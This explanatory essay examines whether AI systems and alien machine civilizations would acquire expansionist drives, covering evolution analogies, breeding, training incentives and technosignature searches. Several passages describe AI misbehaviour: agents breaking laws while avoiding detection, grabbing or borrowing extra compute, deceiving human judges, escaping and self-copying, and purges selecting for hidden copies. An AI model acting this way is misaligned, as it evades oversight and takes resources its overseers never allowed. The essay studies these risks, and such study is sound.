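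### What the evolution analogy can support

Yudkowsky and Soares are known for comparing AI training to evolution. Their standard example is contraception, which people now use even though selection favored those who had children. They don't use the comparison to predict that AI systems will have the same drives as animals. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2025) paraphrases one of their core arguments as saying that we can infer little about what a mind will want in other circumstances from knowing that it came from natural selection or from training on data.

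They use evolution as evidence that the results of training are hard to predict. Their argument that strange goals would be dangerous relies on a version of the convergence claim, so showing that AI systems have no inherited drives does not answer it.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) disputed the analogy between evolution and AI training. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly spread to many new areas and the methods that kept it safe stop working. People who expect one often point out that human abilities grew rapidly after a long period of slow evolution.

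Pope thinks humanity's takeoff had a cause that AI training lacks. At a conservative two updates a second, a human brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a twenty-year generation, while natural selection takes a single step. For most of history, nearly everything a person learned was lost when they died. Progress sped up enormously once people could pass on even a little of this learning through culture. AI developers have no similar untapped source of learning, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large network, and they keep what it learns.

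Pope separately argues that hunter-gatherers and city dwellers get their motives from two different training runs with nearly the same starting point. A person who grows up in a city learns from the rewards that the city offers. Contraception is therefore not an example of one finished system that behaves differently in a new place, though people who cite it often describe humans as trained on the savanna and then released into the modern world, where they went wrong.

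This is a fair correction, but a similar problem arises in what gets rewarded. Genes influence which experiences a child finds rewarding, in ways that suited life on the savanna. Sugar still tastes good in places where it is cheap enough for people to eat so much that they become ill. Engineers make the corresponding choice when they decide what to score, and they too could choose something that works well in their tests and badly later. As Pope stresses, engineers do have the advantage that they can stop a training run and change it, whereas natural selection can't intervene when a child starts to learn the wrong thing.

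On Pope's account, AI training is more like a childhood than like evolution, and the closest counterpart to an alien's inherited drives would be the scoring rules that engineers write. If that is right, we would learn very little about a system that engineers had scored for something other than ambition by finding that selection had made every alien ambitious.

Critics also doubt that contraception shows much about how well engineers can instill a goal. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that no genome could reliably produce adults who want something as abstract as spreading their genes, whatever environment they grow up in. Natural selection's failure to do so is then very weak evidence that engineers will fail, since they can adjust an AI's "brain" directly. Modern language models can also explain in detail what their developers want from them, while no genome contains the idea of genetic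 fitness. But an agent can understand a goal without having it. Biologists, for example, understand genetic fitness and still use contraception.

The essay does accept the weak conclusion that selecting agents by some criterion can produce agents that don't aim to satisfy it. Human evolution shows that this is possible, but not how often it happens in neural networks. The essay argues that direct evidence about trained systems should now replace the analogy.

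### Kinder aliens

Yudkowsky and Soares also compare AI with evolved aliens, and they are more hopeful about the aliens. In another part of the supplement, *Human Values Are Contingent*, they suggest that empathy began as a shortcut for predicting other people. Our ancestors had similar brains, so each could predict another by imagining being that person. This machinery is not cleanly separated from our own feelings, which is why we wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe.

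An AI system can't take this shortcut, because it doesn't start with a humanlike brain or body. It has to learn about human pain as a fact about something unlike itself. Aliens who lived in groups of similar creatures could take the shortcut, though not all of them would. Some might cooperate only with close relatives, as ants do, or only after working out the terms explicitly. Yudkowsky and Soares say they would be sad but not shocked if only 1 percent of alien species cared about outsiders. They still think such care is much more likely to arise in an alien society than to appear spontaneously in an AI system trained on artificial tasks and human text.

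Zador and LeCun argued optimistically in Scientific American that AI need not want to dominate because it did not evolve. Yudkowsky and Soares infer from the same fact that it need not care about anyone either. Both inferences could be right. A machine with neither ambition nor kindness would have no inherited reason either to take people's resources or to leave them alone. Its behavior would then depend on its goals and on whether the convergence claim is true.

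### Breeding instead of evolution

Some critics of the evolution analogy prefer to compare AI training with controlled breeding, in which people set the criteria for which individuals reproduce. Breeding uses the same inheritance as natural selection but can produce the opposite result. Cane toads at the front of the Australian invasion evolved to travel farther because only the fastest travelers reached the front. A breeder who bred only the toads that stayed near their shelters could presumably have produced more sedentary toads.

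Dogs, the usual example, descend from wolves, but after thousands of years of living with people and centuries of deliberate breeding, most are friendly to humans and rarely attack unprovoked. The breeds most likely to attack are mostly ones that people bred for aggression. Humans bred just as carefully to be friendly and to accept correction would probably behave that way in any ordinary situation. Engineers also have much finer control than breeders, because a gradient step adjusts every parameter at once, while a breeder has to wait for a useful mutation or combination of genes.

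Others reply that selection affects only what gets checked. Tigers can be bright orange and still hide in green vegetation because deer can't easily tell the two colors apart, so deer eyesight put no pressure on tigers to be green. AI systems could likewise have traits that no test detects and that become important only later. Even breeders, who start with an animal they know well, get results they didn't want, such as pugs that struggle to breathe. AI developers start with less knowledge, since nobody fully understands what goes on inside a large neural network.

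The tiger example may exaggerate how freely a network's untested behavior can vary. Researchers have found that training tends to produce relatively simple solutions, and engineers can specify the behavior they want in billions of examples. Training can produce networks that write perfect English, while nobody could breed a dog to speak it. If the examples are well chosen, a network may behave sensibly in situations they don't cover. But engineers could still choose the wrong examples, or the simplest solution that fits them might not be the one the engineers intended.

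The gap in testing is especially wide for expansion into space, because no AI system has yet had the chance to launch an interstellar probe. Engineers can select only on behavior they can observe, just as a breeder can select only on what dogs do in the kennel. They can reward restraint in acquiring money, computing time and access, and hope that it extends to space. This is the same kind of extrapolation as predicting how an alien with old motives would respond to a new opportunity, except that engineers can vary the training and test how far the restraint extends in smaller cases.

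### Tasks that reward acquisition

Training could still make an AI system acquisitive, even without competition or reproduction, if gathering resources helps it score well. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent begins a task by getting extra computing time with probability p. It succeeds in 60 percent of attempts with the extra time and 50 percent without it. Its expected score is

0.6p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.1p

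The score rises with p, so training will make the agent get extra computing time more often. If the engineers subtract 0.15 from the score whenever it does so, the expected score becomes 0.5 − 0.05p, and training will discourage the behavior. The engineers have to think of adding this penalty and notice every way the agent can get extra time. If the agent can borrow time from another team's account without lowering its score, training will favor borrowing.

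In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope answers such worries by saying that developers should not reward AI systems for bad actions. This is good advice, but one reader pointed out that it assumes developers are trying to make their systems safe. Even responsible developers will sometimes want an acquisitive system. For example, a company that trains an agent to trade shares or run a business will score it on how much money it makes.

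An agent trained on tasks where extra computing time helps could learn to seek it as an instrumental subgoal or as something closer to a drive. An agent that gets extra time because it has worked out that the task requires it should stop when the task is easy, while an agent with a drive for computing time would keep collecting it. If more computing time helps in every training task, both agents earn the same score, so training doesn't favor either one. Engineers could distinguish them by including tasks in which extra resources are useless or lower the score.

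A standing taste of this kind would be the closest thing in AI to an inherited drive. It would come from training scores instead of ancestors, but it would operate in the same way, whether or not it served the agent's other goals. As with an inherited drive, it would be hard to predict how the taste would develop, such as whether a taste for computing time would turn into a desire for stars.

### Ambition learned from human text

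Evolution could also influence AI systems through what people write. Natural selection gave humans ambition, jealousy and a wish to survive, and people express these in the novels, memoirs, business advice and internet arguments that language models learn from.

*Grounding value learning in evolutionary psychology* argues that evolutionary theory does not predict how AI systems behave. That is true of the direct effects of selection, but less clearly true of a system built to imitate people. A commenter on the essay warned that copying human values would not make an AI system safe, because those values include self-preservation. The commenter thought ambition, hierarchy and dominance were even more dangerous.

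Yudkowsky and Soares reply to a related claim, that imitating friendly people will make an AI system friendly. They point out that nobody has to get drunk to predict what drunk people will say. Similarly, a language model could describe a conqueror's desires accurately without having any of them. If so, imitation guarantees neither kindness nor ambition.

Once a language model can act, it may matter less to the people affected whether it has a motive or only predicts what a character with that motive would do. An actor who plays a thief steals nothing because the jewels are props, but a language model that plays a ruthless businessman while controlling a bank account might move real money. Ambition that comes from a role would probably be less steady than an animal's, though, since a change of role could end it.

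The second phase of training affects which roles the system usually plays. Engineers reward answers that sound like a helpful assistant, which should make the ruthless businessman rarer. They have plenty of other human material to work with, because people also write about fairness, contentment and the emptiness of success. Pope wrote in 2023 that models get their values much more from data than from the details of the training method. Since then, developers have begun to rely on long runs of reinforcement learning for their "reasoning" models. As a system learns more from task scores, its motives may depend more on what those tasks reward and less on what people wrote.

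Alien machines could also acquire their makers' motives by imitation. If an ambitious species trained its AI on its own literature, its machine successors might expand partly because their makers had evolved to want more, even though nobody had bred the machines. But our language models learn from human writing, so the motives they pick up by imitation are human ones. We can study those in people and in the text itself, without guessing what evolution did on another planet.

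## Whether engineered minds later come under natural selection

Even if an AI system comes out of training without inherited drives, its descendants could acquire them if AI systems began to compete and the winners left more copies. The difference between evolved aliens and engineered machines would then be temporary. How likely this is depends mostly on who decides which systems get copied, both on Earth in the coming years and among the machine successors of alien civilizations, which may have been spreading for millions of years.

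### Competition between companies

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, because natural selection may come to dominate AI development and tends to produce selfish behavior. By "selfish" he means spreading their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. For example, a male lion that kills a rival's cubs can mate with their mother sooner, so genes for killing cubs spread even though no lion is trying to spread his genes.

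Hendrycks thinks AI systems will easily meet Lewontin's conditions. Companies adapt agents to different jobs, so the agents vary. New agents resemble old ones because developers reuse designs and data or imitate a competitor's product. Some designs spread more than others. None of this requires anything like birth. For example, after Internet Explorer lost its users to Google's Chrome, Microsoft replaced it with a browser built on the same technology as Chrome.

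To show how competition could favor selfishness, Hendrycks imagines a company that tells its agent not to break the law and another that tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that looks profitable. If it judges the risks well, its company should earn more, and other companies will copy the approach. After months without a visible mistake, managers come to see human checks as a waste of money. One careful developer can't stop this, because less careful ones will take its customers. Hendrycks accepts that coordination on an unprecedented scale could end the competition, and therefore the selection.

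### How Darwinian is AI development?

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. Selective breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, but Hendrycks's conclusion about selfishness depends on selection in the wild, which nobody guides.

They borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who does not sort populations into Darwinian and non-Darwinian. He places them along several dimensions, so that a population can be more Darwinian in one respect and less in another. Most computer viruses, for example, multiply at different rates but do not mutate. Empires grow at different rates but have no clear offspring. On the dimensions that matter most here, AI development looks quite unlike evolution in the wild:

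| Dimension | Wild animals | AI systems today |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Mostly small, random mutations and mixing of genes | Mostly planned changes, often large |
| Inheritance | From parents | From many earlier systems, including competitors' |
| What decides who reproduces | Survival and mating, without a plan | Choices by developers, customers and regulators |

Inheritance matters because selection is weaker when competitors can copy each other's advantages. A slow gazelle can't copy a faster one's speed, but if one company publishes a better training method, its competitors can adopt it, so a design that was losing can survive.

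Boudry and Friederich give the most weight to who decides which individuals reproduce. Biologists usually call a species domesticated if people control its breeding. House cats are only partly domesticated by that standard, since most choose their own mates. AI systems are fully domesticated so far. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. The traits that spread among AI systems are therefore ones that somebody wants, but they can still be dangerous, since an army could breed AI systems for their ability to kill.

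Boudry and Friederich use the history of aviation to argue that competition need not force AI developers to select for the wrong traits. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and governments set strict standards. Pan Am went bankrupt partly because the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious failures in its security. They concede that AI can go wrong in many more ways than an airplane or a nuclear reactor, and that engineers understand it less well. In that respect, they compare AI developers to early plant breeders, who knew nothing about genes and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

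The comparison with aviation is reassuring only about harms that customers notice and suffer themselves. Passengers care about safety because they die in crashes. A company whose AI agent wins contracts by lying may be happy with it, because the lies harm other people. Markets should therefore be much more reliable at discouraging agents that cheat their users than agents that cheat everyone else.

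### An experiment with bankrupt calculators

A market can also select for traits that nobody wants. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave populations of twenty agents arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was a reworded version of one of the five most profitable survivors' prompts. The agents did not know the payment rules or how well they were doing, so they could not plan around either.

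In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right 80 percent of the time to break even. Over 25 rounds, average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent. In the other market, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. Average length fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent. Some surviving prompts included instructions such as "You are a silent calculator." In eight of the ten runs of this market, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

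Accuracy collapsed because the model calculates better when it writes out its working, so selecting for short answers also selected for bad ones. Rewording the prompts did not cause the collapse, since accuracy, if anything, rose in populations where the researchers removed agents at random.

Pilgrim and colleagues point out that the surviving agents were paid but did almost nothing useful, which resembles the selfishness Hendrycks describes, although no agent was pursuing its own interest. But the researchers set the prices and could have changed them, so this was controlled breeding with a badly chosen criterion. It produced agents that did little work rather than ambitious ones. The result supports Boudry and Friederich's claim that the outcome depends on what people select for, but it also shows that people can easily select for something by accident.

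### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Their abstract distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection is uncontrolled. In an ecosystem scenario, systems copy themselves and whatever spreads best becomes common.

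The paper's main example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a digital world that Tom Ray built more than thirty years ago. According to *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, from The Brighter Side of News, small self-copying programs competed there for memory and processor time, and nobody gave them a goal. Some evolved into parasites that skipped the resource-intensive steps of copying and took what they needed from nearby programs. Their hosts evolved resistance, and then hyperparasites appeared. None of these programs was intelligent. In its announcement of the paper, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research also illustrates that exploiting others doesn't require intelligence, using the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals far more complex than itself.

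Their other important example, the Darwin Gödel Machine, is closer to current AI development. It picks a programming agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version and tests the result. The new version may in turn be better at improving agents. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think such methods are getting closer to an ecosystem. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that human designers chose the tests, which measure skill at fixing bugs and solving coding problems, and that the scores largely decide which agents have offspring. He seems to be right about this case, because an agent in the archive gains nothing by hoarding computing time unless that improves its score.

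The three also argue that domesticated animals are a misleading comparison. Farmers bred cattle for milk and corn for size, and neither trait makes a species harder to control. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which is what lets people control other species. Boudry answers that engineers have spent decades selecting chess programs for ability, and that these programs now far outplay every grandmaster but are no harder to control.

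Chess is a weak test, because skill at chess would not help a program escape from a computer. Developers now select for skill at programming and at finding security flaws, which would help. Boudry's point that ability is not the same as motive is stronger. Selecting for intelligence makes escape easier for a system that has some reason to escape, but the reason has to come from somewhere else. It could come from instrumental reasoning, but Boudry considers that argument weak, and he and Friederich left it out of their paper.

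Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also object that AI has no single breeder. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose parameters are public, and different users may select for addictiveness, for the ability to get past filters or for usefulness in attacks. To them, this looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry thinks it looks like medieval farming, in which thousands of people bred crops and dogs without a common plan. He expects so many breeders with different tastes to pull AI in many directions instead of toward one selfish type. His answer seems good as long as a person still has to decide to run each copy. The systems that spread will then be ones that somebody finds useful, even if they do a great deal of harm, as cigarettes do.

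### If some systems escape

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would probably evolve a drive to survive and to resist being switched off if they copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for computing time and money over many generations. Boudry also thinks that some systems will probably escape human control eventually, through accident or malice.

Attempts to remove escaped copies could make the problem worse. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare imperfect control to antibiotics, which favor the bacteria that can survive them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one escaped copy in 10,000 has a variation that helps it hide. Each purge destroys 99.9 percent of ordinary copies but only 90 percent of hidden ones, and the survivors multiply until the population is as large as before. Hidden copies are 100 times as likely to survive each purge, so they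 make up about 1 percent of the population after one purge, half after two and 99 percent after three.

Boudry does not expect this to end in catastrophe. Computer viruses and antivirus software have been in an arms race for decades without a permanent winner, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He expects well-behaved AI systems to hunt down the escaped ones. He admits that our ancestors are an exception, since they drove many large animals to extinction, but says those animals had no intelligent defenders. The comparison with computer viruses is less reassuring the faster escaped systems could adapt, because until now people have designed the viruses, and defenders could work at about the same pace.

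The traits a population starts with matter too. One of Boudry's readers pointed out that feral dogs, unlike wolves, descend from animals that people bred for friendliness, and are still more likely to lick a person than to bite. Escaped AI systems might similarly keep much of the helpfulness their developers trained into them. But a dog needs a year or more to produce a new generation, while Hendrycks imagines AI systems that modify themselves thousands of times an hour, so the effects of training could wear off much sooner.

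These writers all agree that controlled breeding and uncontrolled selection can have very different results, and that uncontrolled selection would be dangerous. Boudry also supports a ban on releasing AI agents that copy themselves. They disagree about how close the danger is. Boudry's July 2026 commentary held that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close we are. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), published in the same journal, they cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which AI systems broke into computers and installed copies there. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that this is not yet evolution, but say it makes the ecosystem scenario possible.

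Rana and Singh (2026) complain in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone makes it measurable. An obvious candidate, borrowed from epidemiology, is the average number of working copies an escaped system makes before someone removes it. The population dies out if this number is below one and grows if it is above one. Selection can begin in a growing population once the copies differ in ways that they pass on.

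### Machines that design their successors

Boudry and Friederich also doubt that an AI system far more intelligent than people would submit to blind evolution, because it would design and build its own successors. This argument applies equally to distant machine civilizations.

Planning would change the process. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares natural selection with evolution that the agents direct, and finds that directed evolution adapts faster if the agents learn well enough. But faster adaptation doesn't correct a mistaken objective, and may only bring the system sooner to whatever behavior that objective rewards.

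Selection can also continue among systems that plan. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models programs that design their own descendants while people decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive. That amount is the program's fitness. Because a descendant can be completely unlike its parent, fitness does not have to rise, and in principle it could fall slightly with every generation forever.

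The result changes if every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which makes only exact copies of itself. Good designs then can't get lost. Harris proves that if fitness has an upper limit, nearly the whole population ends up close to the highest fitness any design can reach. This happens because growth compounds. A locked design that leaves 2 copies per generation gains on one that leaves 1.9 by a factor of about 170 in a hundred generations. Exact copying prevents new variation, but it doesn't stop selection among designs that already differ.

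Harris also shows when such a population would become deceptive. If people judge the programs, and fooling the judges adds to a program's fitness on top of its real ability, selection favors both ability and deception. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that a language model's apparent deception serves no interest of its own, because the model's future propagation doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. It could depend on that if impressing human judges decided which models had successors. Harris suggests using objective tests instead of human judges, but these can also have bad effects. The number of tokens is an objective measure, and selecting on it ruined the silent calculators' accuracy.

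### Would machine civilizations escape selection?

In Scientific American, Rees and Livio argue that chemistry and metabolism limit how powerful a living brain can be, that electronic minds have no such limits, and that machines may overtake people within a century or two. The machines could then last for billions of years. Some planets had a head start on Earth of a billion years or more, so any alien civilization we detected would very probably be electronic. It might not live on a planet, since machines need neither air nor water and large structures might be easier to build without gravity.

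They make the modest claim that such machines need not expand, because natural selection will not shape them. They also believe that we could not understand the machines' motives, which makes it hard to say how many would choose not to expand.

A common objection is that machines could avoid natural selection only by staying in one place. Machines that spread would have to adapt to different materials and energy sources, and the speed of light would prevent them from coordinating their changes. Their descendants would diverge into something like a tree of life, and the branches that copied themselves most successfully would become the most common.

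If a colony 1,000 light-years from home changed its design, the news would take 1,000 years to reach home, and an order to reverse the change would take another 1,000 to get back. In that time, ships traveling at a tenth of the speed of light could carry the new design 200 light-years farther. In our part of the galaxy, a sphere of that radius contains roughly 100,000 stars.

Copying errors, on the other hand, are fairly easy to prevent. Suppose a machine's design takes up a quadrillion bits, and each copy gets one bit in ten billion wrong. Boudry and Friederich give about that rate as the upper limit for mutations in the DNA of plants and animals. A new colony could receive five copies and settle every bit by majority vote. For a mistake to survive, at least three of the five copies would have to be wrong in the same place:

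10 × (10⁻¹⁰)³ = 10⁻²⁹ per bit, or about 10⁻¹⁴ for the whole design

The factor of 10 is the number of ways to choose three copies out of five. If the machines did this at a hundred billion stars, the chance of even one surviving error would be about one in a thousand. The calculation assumes that errors in different copies are independent, so it does not cover a flaw in the voting procedure.

Deliberate changes and learning are harder to control. Machines must change to cope well with surprises, but those that learn will gradually diverge from their relatives. Their abilities could still change without changing their final goals. Each colony could carry its own safeguards and inspect its neighbors without waiting for orders from home. Bostrom lists keeping one's final goals unchanged as a convergent means, so if the convergence claim is true, spreading machines would have a reason to suppress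 selection on their goals. No one knows whether they could keep doing so for millions of years.

Machines that stay at home might still come under selection. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that a population can evolve even if its members never reproduce, because some are better than others at persisting. Among machine civilizations, this kind of selection would favor quiet ones if expansion provokes dangerous enemies, but would favor those that have spread to other stars if the main danger is the death of their home star.

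### Selection at the frontier

In his 1998 paper "Burning the Cosmic Commons", the economist Robin Hanson studied what competition would do to interstellar colonists. He assumed that nobody could own an unsettled place before reaching it. In a passage quoted in *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, he wrote that far from where the expansion began, colonists at the front should "primarily value whatever it takes to stay at the leading edge."

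For example, suppose that suitable stars are ten light-years apart and ships travel at a tenth of the speed of light, so each trip takes 100 years. Some colonists wait 1,000 years at each star before sending out the next ship, and others wait only 100. After 110,000 years, the patient colonists have made 100 trips and are 1,000 light-years from home, while the hasty ones have made 550 trips and are 5,500 light-years away, so everyone at the front is hasty. The same sorting produced fast cane toads in Australia, and it would work just as well on machines, provided that colonies inherit their habits from the colonies that founded them.

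*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (Buhler, 2023) argues more generally that values that encourage expansion will become over-represented among the civilizations that control the most resources, wherever those values came from. A civilization that loves spreading for its own sake should end up with more territory than one that regards building on other worlds as pollution. Buhler expects selection to be much stronger within a civilization, because far more variants can compete there. But selection within a civilization takes time, and if a civilization fixes its values permanently before it starts to spread, only selection between civilizations remains.

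Buhler considers the thesis almost trivially true but is unsure how much it matters. One commenter on the essay thinks the effect within civilizations is fairly weak, because it requires many different agents to compete over a long period. Another points out that if ships can travel at nearly the speed of light, civilizations that are only slightly keen on expansion will spread about as fast as fanatical ones.

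The strongest objection in the essay comes from Carl Shulman, who in 2012 compared agents that want only to spread with agents that want as many people as possible to lead rich, happy lives. The second kind also benefits from having more stars, so it could spread almost as fast as the first and attend to happiness afterward. If most values are like this, selection has little effect on them, because they all lead to nearly the same behavior.

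Shulman's objection applies the convergence claim and makes it a rival to the selection thesis. Either could explain a galaxy full of active machines, but the more strongly agents with different goals converge on expansion, the less selection can favor some goals over others. The selection thesis matters most if convergence is weak and only a few civilizations want to spread.

As with the toads, selection at the frontier can only start after some expansion has occurred. It can also make expansion look more common than it is. Suppose that out of 1,000 civilizations, 999 keep to one star each and the other takes a million. The expander then holds 99.9 percent of all occupied stars, although only 0.1 percent of civilizations expanded. A traveler who visits an occupied star at random should therefore expect to meet expanders. But someone predicting whether a newly built machine will expand, such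 as an AI system on Earth, should use the 0.1 percent figure, if the machine resembles those civilizations in the relevant ways.

### Young machines and old ones

Machine successors are closer to future AI in ability than their makers are, but their motives would depend on how they came about. A scanned brain would keep its inherited drives, and a machine that evolved in something like Tierra would have drives of its own. Only a machine whose makers trained it on data and task scores and chose which versions to keep would get its motives roughly as present AI systems do.

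Even then, the makers' evolutionary past might have little influence on what their machines want. Another commenter on Buhler's essay suggests that if AI systems often end up with goals their makers did not intend, those goals could vary almost at random and would undo much of what natural selection favored in the makers. Such machines would be a good test of the convergence claim, because inherited drives could not explain their behavior.

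The age of a machine civilization matters as much as how it was built. Machines at the edge of a million-year expansion could have been under selection that whole time. They would show which motives spread best, whereas people worried about AI want to know which motives a system has in the first years after its training. The most useful machine successors to study would therefore be very young and still near the planet where they were built. They would also be among the hardest to find, since they would have had little time to build anything visible from another star.

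## What an empty sky adds to the evidence

Astronomers look for works much larger than a young machine civilization could build, and so far they have confirmed none. What we can learn about motives from this depends on what the searches could have detected and how many civilizations there were to detect.

### What astronomers have searched

The best-known search of other galaxies used WISE, a NASA satellite that mapped the whole sky in infrared light. Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, looked for galaxies that glow too strongly in the infrared for the starlight they contain, as a galaxy full of Dyson spheres would. They covered about 100,000 galaxies, while the only earlier peer-reviewed search had covered 163. None could have been turning more than 85 percent of its starlight into waste heat. Fifty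 could have been turning more than half, but Griffith and colleagues presume that these are natural. Galaxies forming many stars contain a lot of dust, which also absorbs light and glows in the infrared.

Such searches could detect a civilization that used a few percent of the starlight in a dust-free galaxy, but a dusty galaxy could hide one that used far more. A later paper in the same series, *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2026), puts the limits from earlier work at roughly 50 to 80 percent of a galaxy's light. It also describes a search of about three million galaxies, from which the astronomer Lacki concluded that galaxy-spanning societies effectively do not exist in the observable universe. But Lacki's limits apply only to civilizations that completely enclose their galaxies and give off waste heat at very low temperatures.

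Radio searches have also found nothing on this scale. *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025) concludes that at most about one in a million fairly large galaxies contains a radio beacon that appears as powerful as a whole galaxy. This limit doesn't apply to civilizations that don't broadcast.

*WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) uses a standard rule for searches that find nothing. With 95 percent confidence, the share of galaxies with a detectable civilization is below about 3 divided by the number of galaxies searched. For 100,000 galaxies, the limit is about 3 in 100,000. This strongly limits how many galaxies contain detectable civilizations, but not what share of civilizations expand.

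### Dyson sphere candidates in the Milky Way

Other astronomers look for Dyson spheres around single stars. In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) searched about five million stars and picked out seven small red ones that seemed to give off too much infrared light. The excess was between 7 and 17 percent of each star's total output, about what a partial Dyson sphere might produce. Later work added three more candidates.

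WISE's images are blurry, so a dusty galaxy almost directly behind a star can look like part of the star. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, compared each star's exact position with the center of the infrared glow and looked for faint neighbors in sharper images. Radio observations had already traced one candidate's infrared excess to a galaxy behind it. Ren and colleagues found strong signs of the same problem in two more candidates, weaker signs in five, and no obvious sign in the remaining two.

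*Project Hephaistos* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) used the James Webb Space Telescope to look at two of the ten, including one of the two that had seemed clean. In both cases the extra infrared light came from a distant galaxy about one arcsecond from the star, roughly the width of a small coin seen from four kilometers away.

Zackrisson and colleagues also explain why the original team expected so few of these coincidences. The team calculated that about 12 stars in a million would have a suitable galaxy close behind them. It applied this rate to the 200,000 stars that WISE detected at the longer infrared wavelengths, which gives two or three. But WISE could have detected a star at those wavelengths only because a galaxy behind it added its light. Applying the rate to all five million stars gives about 60. This is an overestimate, because other checks would have removed some of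 them, but it shows that chance alignments could plausibly explain every candidate.

Nobody has examined all ten this closely, so a few remain unexplained. Even if every one turns out to be natural, five million stars are only about 0.005 percent of the stars in the Milky Way.

A civilization could also spread widely without building anything these searches would detect. Griffith and colleagues point out that humanity's solar panels fall short of surrounding the Sun by a factor of about 10¹⁷, while our most distant probes fall short of the nearest star by a factor of only a few thousand. They infer that a civilization able to build Dyson spheres could easily travel between stars. But a civilization might reach thousands of stars long before it could enclose one. The infrared surveys therefore test for very heavy energy use, which is only one possible form of expansion.

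### Why fast expansion is hard to see

Suppose a civilization a billion light-years away starts to expand at 99 percent of the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, its first ships would get here about ten million years after the light from their departure. At half the speed of light, they would arrive a billion years after the light, so anyone living here would have about a hundred times as long to notice the civilization before its ships arrived.

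Once an expander's ships had arrived, a species like ours could probably no longer evolve here. We should therefore expect to find ourselves in a place that no expander has reached, however common expanders are elsewhere. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can exist only in some of the places or times under study.

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, give a formula for its size. Let M be the average number of expanders that started close enough and long enough ago for their light to have reached us. If they all spread at a fraction v of the speed of light, then

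average number visible but not yet here = M(1 − v³)

v is cubed because the region from which ships could have reached us is v times as wide, in each of three dimensions, as the region from which light could have. If M is 3 and no expander has reached us, the chance of seeing none is about 7 percent if expanders travel at 0.5 times the speed of light, 44 percent at 0.9 times and 91 percent at 0.99 times.

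*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) uses this effect in a model of the universe's history. It assumes that some civilizations expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they control and stop only when they meet one another. If these civilizations spread faster than about three-quarters of the speed of light, observers like us are more likely to see none than to see one. The paper estimates that they already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe and that we might meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years.

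A commenter under *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* objected that fast expansion does not really solve the puzzle. If intelligent life were common and spread this fast, the universe would have filled up early, and most civilizations with an empty sky would have lived long before us. But Hanson and colleagues think we are early. They assume evolution must pass through several very unlikely steps, so a planet's chance of producing advanced life rises steeply with the time available. With six such steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. Since small stars can shine for trillions of years, more than 99 percent of advanced life should appear after today, unless something prevents it. Expanders who take all the empty space would prevent it, which would explain why we appeared so early.

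This explanation depends on whether planets around small, long-lived stars can support advanced life, and astronomers don't know. Hanson and colleagues also infer the high speed partly from the fact that we see no expanders, so their model is not independent evidence that expanders exist. But it shows that an empty sky is compatible with expansion being common.

The nearest expanders could also be beyond the galaxies that astronomers have searched best. Olson (2018), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, modeled 81 scenarios with different expansion speeds and assumptions about when life appears. In nearly all of them, astronomers would have to look at least 250 million light-years away to expect even one visible civilization. In every scenario with expansion at nine-tenths of the speed of light, the expected number was below one however far they looked.

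### Machines that spread quietly

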